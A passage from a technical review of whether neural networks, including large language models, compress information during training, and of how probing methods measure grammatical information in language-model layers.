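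A method that does well in tests on rectangles may still do badly on a trained network. Butakov and colleagues prove that principal component analysis can discard any amount of information, even when it minimises the reconstruction error. For example, if one direction varies widely but contains only noise, and another varies slightly but determines the label, keeping only the first gives the better reconstruction but loses all information about the label.

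### Geiger's review and the geometric reading

Geiger's table has 20 entries, including the original study. Six report compression, five report none, and nine report mixed results. The breakdown by estimator follows.

| Estimator | Observed | Mixed | Not observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binning, including one version with hashing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Binning together with a kernel or noise method | 0 | 3 | 0 |
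| Kernel density alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity matrices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural and other variational methods | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other methods, including exact calculation | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The studies also differ in their networks, tasks and training methods, so these counts are not a sound basis for ranking the estimators. But the counts show that compression is far less regular than the original experiment's 50 similar curves suggested.

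Geiger explains the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of compression. In information-theoretic compression, a layer loses the ability to distinguish some inputs. In geometric compression, activations move closer together relative to the estimator's scale but remain distinct. Since most deterministic networks keep the inputs in a dataset distinct, a falling curve usually reflects geometric compression.

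An estimator can show compression because the activations within each class cluster together or because all the activations shrink. Halving every activation has the same effect on a binned estimate as doubling the bin width. Clustering explains the results for saturating units, while shrinking may explain why penalties on large weights so often produce compression. Goldfeld and colleagues had emphasised clustering, and Geiger added shrinking. If an estimator that rescales itself to each layer, like the adaptive kernel, still shows compression, the likely cause is clustering, because rescaling largely rules out shrinking. On this view, results from two estimators do not really conflict, because their plots show different quantities under the same axis labels.

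The review also weakens the link between compression and generalisation. Convolutional layers often keep all the images in a dataset distinct throughout training, and the networks still perform well. Geometric compression isn't necessary for good performance either, because the noisy network with constrained weights did well without clustering. Geiger still finds the plots useful as a summary of how a layer's geometry changes during training.

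### Exact calculation, and a dispute about samples

Lorenzen and colleagues made their exact calculations on networks that rounded activations to 8 bits, or 256 levels. On the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU, and the last hidden layer compressed with tanh. The other hidden layers of the tanh network stayed almost constant. With 4-bit activations, the results looked more like the binned estimates from 2017, but the networks also fitted the data less well.

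They concluded that the original results were not artifacts of binning. This holds for the tanh network's last hidden layer, where the network itself discards information, but does not extend to the earlier layers. They also confirmed that changing the number of bins gives qualitatively different results for the same network.

On MNIST, they also trained a ReLU network that narrowed to two units. The network showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but their information stayed at the maximum in every layer except the last.

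Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, argue that finite information can still be impossible to estimate. To demonstrate this, they drew 1,000 samples of D independent binary digits, for D from 1 to 20. With fair digits, the true entropy is D bits, but the plug-in estimate began to fall short at about seven digits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

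Twenty binary digits have about a million possible patterns, so 1,000 samples contain almost no repeats, and the estimate depends only on the number of samples. If training reduced a layer's true information from 20 bits to 15, the estimated curve would stay nearly flat.

By their rule, about 800 samples suffice for seven binary units and 10,000 for ten. An eight-unit layer with 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 10¹⁹, and would need about 10³⁵ samples. They therefore consider the estimates of Lorenzen and colleagues unreliable, especially where the estimates start near the logarithm of the dataset's size. They concede that a layer might use far fewer states than it could, but a researcher cannot know that in advance.

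The two sides estimate different quantities. Lorenzen and colleagues measure how well a layer distinguishes the inputs in a given dataset. On the original task, the dataset contains every possible input, so there is no sampling error. Nothnagel and Geiger want the information over all inputs that could occur. MNIST is only a sample of possible handwritten digits, and a layer that separates all 70,000 of its images could carry far more than log₂ 70,000, or 16.1 bits, about digits in general. Lorenzen and colleagues say they leave this uncertainty out. The objection therefore limits what we can conclude about new images from their MNIST results, but does not affect their exact result on the original task.

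### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then ran experiments with binary networks, in which each fully connected hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, with many strengths of weight penalty. They aimed to measure only layers narrow enough for the available samples, though they note that two layers on the original task were too wide. They measured compression as the fall from a layer's highest information to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. Compression was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

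This counts any fall in information, whenever it occurs. In the plotted networks, the information was highest at the first epoch, because random weights produce varied binary patterns. One MNIST network compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs and ended just above log₂ 10 bits, which suggests roughly one pattern per digit. A CIFAR-10 network, trained to sort colour photographs, compressed before it had learned much about the labels. So the study shows that real information loss is common in small binary networks, but not that it usually comes in a separate late phase.

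They also compared accuracy with the information each network retained about its input at the end of training, across random starts and weight penalties. A negative correlation means that networks retaining less information were more accurate, as the 2017 theory would suggest. The correlations ranged from −0.76, for one type of network on MNIST, to +0.86, for another on a dataset of clothing images. Of the 19 they report, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. A strong weight penalty can lower both retained information and accuracy by making a network discard useful information along with the useless, so these correlations cannot isolate the effect of compression. They still rule out a general rule that more compressed networks are more accurate.

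Such careful estimates are possible only for very narrow layers. For larger networks, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) instead measures how much of a layer's input a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. The paper compares trained layers with random ones in nine image classifiers and finds that the effect of training differs between architectures. The direction of the difference between trained and random layers stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when the largest nonlinear decoder tested replaced the linear one. The paper does not present the score as Shannon information, and comparing finished networks with random ones cannot reveal a compression phase during training.

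The table below compares the 2017 claims with the evidence from small networks and image classifiers. Researchers later revived the compression claim for large language models, using a different estimator called soft entropy.

| Claim in 2017 | Evidence since | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers first gain information about the label | Most studies agree, though some estimates are far too low and some convolutional layers start near the maximum | Mostly survived |
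| Layers then lose information about the input | Real loss in some noisy, quantised and binary networks; in most other deterministic networks, the curves reflect clustering or shrinking | Survived in part, with a different meaning for most networks |
| Deep networks in general have a compression phase | Six of the reviewed studies observed compression, nine had mixed results and five did not observe it | Not supported |
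| Randomness in the training updates causes compression | Tanh networks compress without it, and constraining the weights can prevent compression | Refuted as a necessary cause |
| Compression helps networks generalise | Correlations with accuracy in both directions; some networks generalise well without compressing | Not supported as a general rule |

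## The compression claim returns for large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that this training has the two phases claimed in 2017. They studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each checkpoint and estimated how much information the activations carried about the text before and after each token.

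In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the information first rose. Information about the preceding text then fell, roughly when the prediction error began to level off. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the information also rose at first, but it then oscillated without much compression.

### How soft entropy works

Binning is impractical for models of this size. Fifty bins per unit would multiply the memory needed by 50, and the largest OLMo2 model has 64 layers of 5,120 units. The group instead used soft entropy, a smooth version of binning from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

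1. Take the activation z that a layer produces for one token and divide it by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw n = 100 reference directions w₁, …, wₙ at random from the same sphere.
3. Calculate the cosine between the activation and each direction, and turn the cosines into shares that add up to 1:

   pᵢ = exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε).

The temperature ε sets how soft the assignment is, from nearly the whole share going to the closest direction at a low temperature, as in ordinary binning, to almost equal shares at a high one. The estimator averages the shares over all tokens in the sample, takes the entropy of the result and divides it by log n, so that it lies between 0 and 1. It does the same for each group of tokens with the same label, such as every occurrence of the word "bank". It then averages these conditional entropies, weighted by how common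 each label is, and subtracts that average from the overall entropy. Finally, it averages the results over all layers.

This estimates I(X;Z) when the label is the current token and I(Y;Z) when the label is the next token, where Z stands for the activations.

Suppose two equally common tokens have activations at right angles to each other, and the only two reference directions happen to point the same way as those activations. The activation identifies the token, so it carries 1 bit of information about the token. The estimate is 1.00 bits at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.47 bits at 0.5 and 0.16 bits at 1.

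### Length, temperature and the other choices

The first step removes length, so doubling every activation leaves the estimate unchanged. This rules out the artifacts that growing or shrinking activations caused in small networks. But it also means that two activations pointing the same way count as identical, however much their lengths differ. Conklin and colleagues reply that cosines are standard in language research, and they cite work suggesting that length mostly encodes how common a word is.

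Angles also depend on where the origin lies. Suppose the activations in the two-token example are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds 10 to every coordinate. The distance between them stays the same, but the angle shrinks from 90 degrees to about 5. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimate drops from 1.00 bits to 0.08. This could matter in practice because language-model activations can crowd into a narrow cone, and Conklin notes that soft entropy is related to this crowding.

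Conklin and colleagues set the temperature by a formula, approximately

ε = 1 / √(2d ln n),

where d is the number of units in a layer. For 5,120 units and 100 directions, this gives about 0.0046. The value looks tiny, but cosines between random directions in such a large space are tiny too, typically around 0.014. Dividing one by the other gives about 3 at any width, so the formula makes wide and narrow models more comparable. It does not identify which differences between activations matter to the network.

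Using only 100 directions also limits which differences between activations the estimate can detect. The shares depend only on the 100 cosines, so a difference at right angles to all 100 directions has no effect on them. However, random directions will usually pick up part of any large difference.

The paper and its appendices report the following variations.

| Choice | Main setting | Alternatives tried | Result |
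|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Web text | Instruction data and exam questions | Same two phases in the 7B model, with higher values |
| Reference directions | 100 | 50 | Same two phases, with slightly higher values |
| Weight of each label | By frequency | All labels equal | Same two phases |
| Length of the label | One to three tokens | Four tokens | Two phases at every length, but see below |
| Temperature | Set by the formula | None reported | |
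| Similarity measure | Cosine | None reported | |
| Layers | Average of all layers | None reported | |

The missing temperature test is the most important gap, because temperature plays the same role as bin width and kernel width, which decided several of the disputes over small networks. Halving the number of directions is a weak substitute because, even if the group recalculated the temperature to match, the temperature changed by less than 10%. The average over layers could also hide opposite changes in different layers.

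In the thesis, Conklin had tested the estimator on samples from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose entropy is known exactly. Soft entropy was more accurate than full binning and slightly less accurate than clustering. These results support the estimator's accuracy in simple cases, but a layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, and Conklin concedes that a single Gaussian is not very representative of its activations.

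### What the model loses

The model can still tell its inputs apart. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability one, a standard language model gives every possible prompt its own final activation, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Activations change smoothly with the weights, so two prompts can share a final activation only at exceptional weight values, which gradient descent has zero probability of reaching. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same activation. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at all positions in a layer.

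The theorem assumes smooth units, exact arithmetic and plain gradient descent, whereas the OLMo2 developers used a variant of gradient descent called AdamW. Unless these differences matter a great deal, the exact information about a fixed set of prompts stays constant throughout training, as it did in most layers of the small tanh networks. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the related point that the activations determine the text, and that the hard part is computing the text from them efficiently.

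Conklin and colleagues compute a value for one sample of text that they claim is useful for comparisons, not an estimate of the true entropy of the activations. What that value measures depends heavily on the label. The model's real input is all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens in these experiments, but most long passages occur only once, so the group used only the last one, two, three or four tokens as the label.

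This allows another explanation for the fall. At the start of training, the activations for "bank" might all point in roughly the same direction. As the model learns to distinguish river banks from savings banks, these activations spread out. The conditional entropy for "bank" rises, and if the overall entropy rises less, the estimated information about the input falls. Yet the model now represents more of its input, because its activations for "bank" also reflect the context.

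Conklin's thesis describes this process in BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. At first, the activations for different tokens moved apart. Later, each token's activations spread out and overlapped more with those of other tokens, while pairs and triples of tokens became easier to separate. *Learning is Forgetting* reports a similar contrast between fully trained models. In those with better benchmark scores, a smaller share of the measured information was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it.

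With longer labels of three or four tokens, the estimate still fell late in training, so the spread cannot come only from the immediately preceding words, though it could come from text further back. Information about the following text also fell, which differs from the 2017 account. Conklin and colleagues suggest that input and output are hard to separate in language because every stretch of text is output at one point and input at the next.

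### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues make the stronger claim that training brings models close to optimal compression. They measure this with the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), which they call optimality. A value of 1 means the activations carry as much information about the following text as about the preceding text. They treat 1 as the limit, but note that the true information bottleneck curve can be stricter. They could calculate that curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

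The limit follows from the data processing inequality, which requires X to contain everything the network used to produce Z. A label of one to four tokens omits any earlier context the network used. If a word ten tokens back determines the next token, an activation could carry more information about the next token than about the current one, and the ratio could exceed 1 without any error.

Rare labels create a separate problem. Suppose every four-token sequence in the sample occurs only once. Each conditional entropy then comes from a single activation, whether the label is the text before or after it. The two information estimates are therefore equal, and the ratio is exactly 1 for any network, trained or untrained. Real samples are less extreme, but longer labels bring them closer to this case. The paper reports that optimality rises with label length, and this effect probably accounts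 for at least part of the rise.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the four-token estimates are noisy, and some cross the supposed limit. They find that estimates for shorter labels begin to settle by 5,000 samples. They do not report a null model with shuffled labels.

They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks. Models with a higher ratio, measured with one-token labels, tended to score better (a rank correlation of 0.52). Models with less information about the current token also tended to score better (−0.38), but information about the next token alone had almost no correlation with scores (0.08). The ratio had almost no correlation with scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07).

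These correlations provide little evidence about a compression phase, because they compare models at the end of training. Models in the same family also share data and methods, so the 47 models are not 47 independent cases. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how well the activations distinguished answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected, so better models tended to carry more information about human preferences.

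### Tests with other measures

The closest independent test measures geometry instead of information. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined checkpoints of OLMo2 and of Pythia, an older family of open models. They calculated the share pᵢ of the activations' variance that lies along each of their main directions, and from these shares the effective rank,

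exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If ten directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 10. If one direction has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.6, even though inputs still differ along all ten.

The effective rank collapsed briefly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell. Li and colleagues looked only at the final token of each text and mainly at the last layer, but they found the same pattern in the intermediate layers. Their method subtracts the average activation, so a shared offset like the one in the two-token example should not affect it. The agreement on the 7B model therefore makes it less likely that the late contraction is an artifact of soft entropy.

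This compression does not show that information is lost. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. So the model needed the lower-variance directions for this task, not the top ten.

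The group also reproduced the expansion and contraction in a simple linear model. The contraction occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the layer had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Neither condition requires the network to discard irrelevant input.

The two measures agree less well on model size. Li and colleagues found all three phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Using soft entropy, Conklin and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training. This is the reverse of the pattern in OLMo2. They attribute the difference to Pythia's much smaller training set, about 300 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. That may be right, but they did not vary data and model size separately. Conklin's thesis, which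 used 50 directions and a different temperature, had also reported a late fall in overall entropy in a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters, but not in BERT.

The link between geometry and performance is uncertain too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that many small OLMo models performed poorly even though their weights had a high effective rank.

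FlowNIB sounds like a more direct test, because it estimates mutual information in language models with a neural estimator based on MINE. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, used it to compare models that read text in both directions with models that read only from left to right. They first fine-tuned each model on a task, then trained a small auxiliary network on each layer's activations to maximise

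α I(X;Z) + (1 − α) I(Z;Y),

while α fell from 1 towards 0. The weight on input information therefore shrinks by design, and the speed of the transition depends on the schedule for α. Their definition of a valid information plane even requires a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The resulting curves cannot show whether language models compress during their original training, and the group had not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

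Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of the input can be recovered from each layer of a network. Their results bear on the claim only indirectly, because they studied fully trained image classifiers, not language models. In most of the networks, nearly 100% of the input variance could be recovered from the first layer, but only 10% to 40% from the last. To find out what training contributed, they copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random weights. Copying the directions to which the weights respond tended to increase how much could be recovered, while copying the relative strengths of those directions reduced it. A similar comparison could separate the effects of training from those of architecture in language models.

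No one appears to have published a test of the OLMo2 result with a second estimator of mutual information, such as clustering, nearest neighbours or a neural bound. Conklin and colleagues explain that clustering all 64 layers of the largest model at about 150 checkpoints would take a great deal of computation. Testing a few layers of the 7B model at a dozen checkpoints would take far less, and repeating the soft-entropy calculation at several temperatures would need no new method.

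## Grammar in language models, or grammar learned by the probe

To find out whether a layer carries a particular property, such as a word's part of speech, researchers usually train a probe on the layer's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations. By 2019, however, researchers were asking how much of the grammar in these results came from the network and how much the probe had learned from its own training data.

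### How a probe works, and why high accuracy is ambiguous

To train a part-of-speech probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network and records the activations for each word. The probe learns to predict each word's tag, such as noun or verb, from that word's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on other sentences.

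A linear probe gives each tag a score that is a weighted sum of the activations, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

softmax(Ah + b).

A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers of its own, for example

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)).

Suppose a probe labels 97% of words with the correct part of speech. The activations might group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, so that the probe only has to find the groups. Or the activations might only identify each word, while the probe learns from the labels that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. The accuracy could be the same in both cases, but in the second the network has not learned any grammar.

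### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

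They tested this on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word. The training data were 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus labelled with 45 tags. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percentages and percentage points, were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
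| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit the capacity of probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

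The choice was harder for a second task, predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on. A multilayer probe reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simpler bilinear probe, but it did even better on the control task, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that simple probes may miss some information about sentence structure, so a researcher might still prefer the more complex one.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's two layers. Earlier studies had found that the first layer was better for predicting parts of speech. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

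Between the first layer and the second, accuracy on random tags fell by 6.0 points and accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6, which gives the 5.4-point rise in selectivity. So the second layer is more selective only because random tags are harder to memorise from it, which does not show that it represents parts of speech better. For word dependencies, the bilinear probe was instead slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 compared with 6.2.

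### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex. They took the estimand to be I(T;R), the mutual information between a word's tag T and its activations R. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct tag. On fresh data, its expected value cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so

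I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

For example, two equally common tags have an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, which shows that the activations carry at least 0.85 bits of information about the tag. If a larger probe raises the probability to 0.99, the lower bound rises to about 0.99 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the larger probe's is closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information, because the probe could not succeed if the information were absent.

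BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they cannot carry more information about the tags than the sentence does. If BERT gives every word in every context its own activations, the sentence can also be recovered from them, so both carry the same information about the tags. Pimentel and colleagues considered distinct activations a mild assumption, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for standard language models. Under this assumption, the equality is known before anyone trains a probe, and it would also hold for a network with random weights that kept its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network.

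They still tested how much BERT's use of context helps in practice. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT gave more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It gave more about the type of dependency between two words in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

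The estimated gain for parts of speech in Turkish was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because under the same assumption BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The estimate was negative because the BERT probe fell further short of a perfect probe than the fastText probe did. So even after a search over 50 probes, the estimation error could be almost as large as the English gain.

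Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. The ideal probe for random tags is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly. But memorising is part of knowing a language, because nobody can deduce a word's meaning from general rules.

Both sides discussed an error that the multilayer probe often made, which was to label singular proper nouns ending in s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more complex probe made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead. Their reply holds if the aim is to find out what the activations contain, but it does not address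 Hewitt and Liang's worry about which distinctions ELMo itself makes.

Pimentel and colleagues conceded that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any. They urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not try to define it themselves.

### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed one such measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples, and Alice can use the probe's predictions to shorten the rest of her message.

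In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the next block cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. The total length is

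L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels),

where pᵢ is the prediction of the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are eight words and two possible tags, in blocks of two, two and four. The first two tags take 2 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct tag in the second block a probability of 0.8, that block takes 0.64 bits. If the probability rises to 0.95 for the last four words, they take 0.30 bits, and the total is 2.94 bits. With random tags, the probe might give 0.5 in the second block and 0.6 in the third, for a total of 6.95 bits. A probe trained on all eight words might label them all correctly in either case. Accuracy would then be the same for both, but the code lengths would differ because they include the bits used while the probe was still learning.

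Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with ten probes, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The table below gives the results for their default probe and the range of online code lengths, in thousands of bits, across all ten probes. Layer 0 contains word vectors that do not depend on context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code, real tags | Range | Code, random tags | Range |
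|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 | 163–173 | 302 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 | 87–96 | 515 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 | 107–116 | 717 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed clearly separated over five seeds.

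Voita and Titov describe their measure as stable across settings. That description is accurate for the real tags and for the order of the results, but less accurate for the random tags, whose code lengths varied by more than 40% on every layer. On layer 1, the random tags took 5.4 times as many bits as the real ones with one probe and 8.8 times as many with another. A researcher can therefore rely on which code is shorter, but not on the exact ratio.

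They also tried a variational code, in which Alice's message includes a description of the probe's weights. Its training method removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. On layer 1, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes ranked the layers in the same order.

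Description length also reverses the ranking by selectivity. The linear probe was more selective on layer 2, but the real tags have a shorter code on layer 1. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random tags gives 419,000 bits on layer 1 and 602,000 on layer 2, so layer 2 ranks higher again. The disagreement therefore comes from subtracting a control, not from replacing accuracy with bits. Parts of speech are easiest to learn from layer 1, while layer 2 has the larger contrast between learning grammar and memorising words.

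Description length still depends on choices that Alice and Bob must agree on in advance, including the type of probe, the training method and the blocks. It also depends on the size of the dataset. With more data, the extra bits due to learning are spread over more labels, so the average description length per label moves closer to the probe's final cross-entropy, which Pimentel and colleagues used.

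### Comparing the controls

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile selectivity with the gain over a baseline. They started by splitting a probe's cross-entropy into parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + misfit.

A probe's cross-entropy includes its misfit, which measures how far its predictions are from the best possible ones. A low cross-entropy can therefore mean that the activations are informative or that the probe fits them well. Zhu and Rudzicz took this as support for Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task.

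The equation supports a weaker claim. The misfit cannot be negative, so a well-fitting probe uncovers information without adding any. But if a probe has a lower cross-entropy on one layer than on another, that layer may contain more information or suit the probe better.

They then showed that both criteria have almost the same error, which is the misfit on the real task minus the misfit on the control. The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag. If the tags were independent of the activations, no probe could have predicted 71% of them on held-out sentences.

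Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT. They report that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They point out that accuracy and cross-entropy correlate about as weakly under the same control, at 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison shows that the choice of control matters no more than the choice of score, and that both can substantially change which probe looks best.

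Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the premise that random tags measure only the probe. Their new method puts a learned prefix, a sequence of adjustable vectors, in front of the text and has the language model GPT-2 predict the label as its next token, without a separate classifier. They compared this method with ordinary probes, both on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

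| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The multilayer probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% when the network's weights were random, although the type of probe and the task were the same. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. The prefix was the least selective method when judged by random tags, with a gap of 20 points compared with 24 for the multilayer probe and 41 for the linear one. But it was the most selective when judged by the random network, with a gap of 81 points compared with 46 and 51 for the other two.

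Li and colleagues favour the conclusion drawn from the random network, but admit they do not know why the prefix performs so badly on it. A prefix changes the network's later computations, whereas an ordinary probe only reads their results. Good performance with a prefix may therefore show what GPT-2 can do when steered, which is not quite the same as what its activations contain.

Subtracting a control also adds the control's estimation error. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used linear probes to look for signs that a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. Such a probe may distinguish the suspect questions from the comparison questions by topic or style alone, so Braun subtracted a baseline for these surface differences. One result then had a p-value of 0.0075, but the test had treated the baseline as fixed. In repeated estimates, the baseline's standard deviation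 was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

Making the probe's limits part of the estimand can settle part of the dispute. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point to V-information, which measures how much information a chosen family of predictors can use. Unlike ordinary mutual information, V-information can rise as a network processes its input, because the network can put the same information into a form that the family can use. "Linear probes can predict parts of speech better from layer 1 than from layer 0" is then a complete claim, and the probe's simplicity is no longer a flaw in the measurement. Researchers still have to justify their choice of family, ideally by showing that later layers use the information in a similar way.

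Mao and colleagues propose removing the correct labels. They train a language model further with random rewards, which cannot teach it which answers are right, and measure how much it improves. In one test, they gave two checkpoints of the same model identical responses and identical random rewards. The later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. Reporting the best run instead of the average would make the gain look much larger. The method also estimates what further training could bring out of a model rather than what a given layer contains.

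### The claim that BERT follows the classical pipeline

Some older language-processing systems tagged parts of speech, then analysed sentence structure, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally determined which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order.

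They used eight labelling tasks and mainly studied a version of BERT with 24 layers. They summarised each task with two statistics. For the first, a probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights s(ℓ) during training. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

Σ ℓ · s(ℓ).

For the second, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

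Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1.

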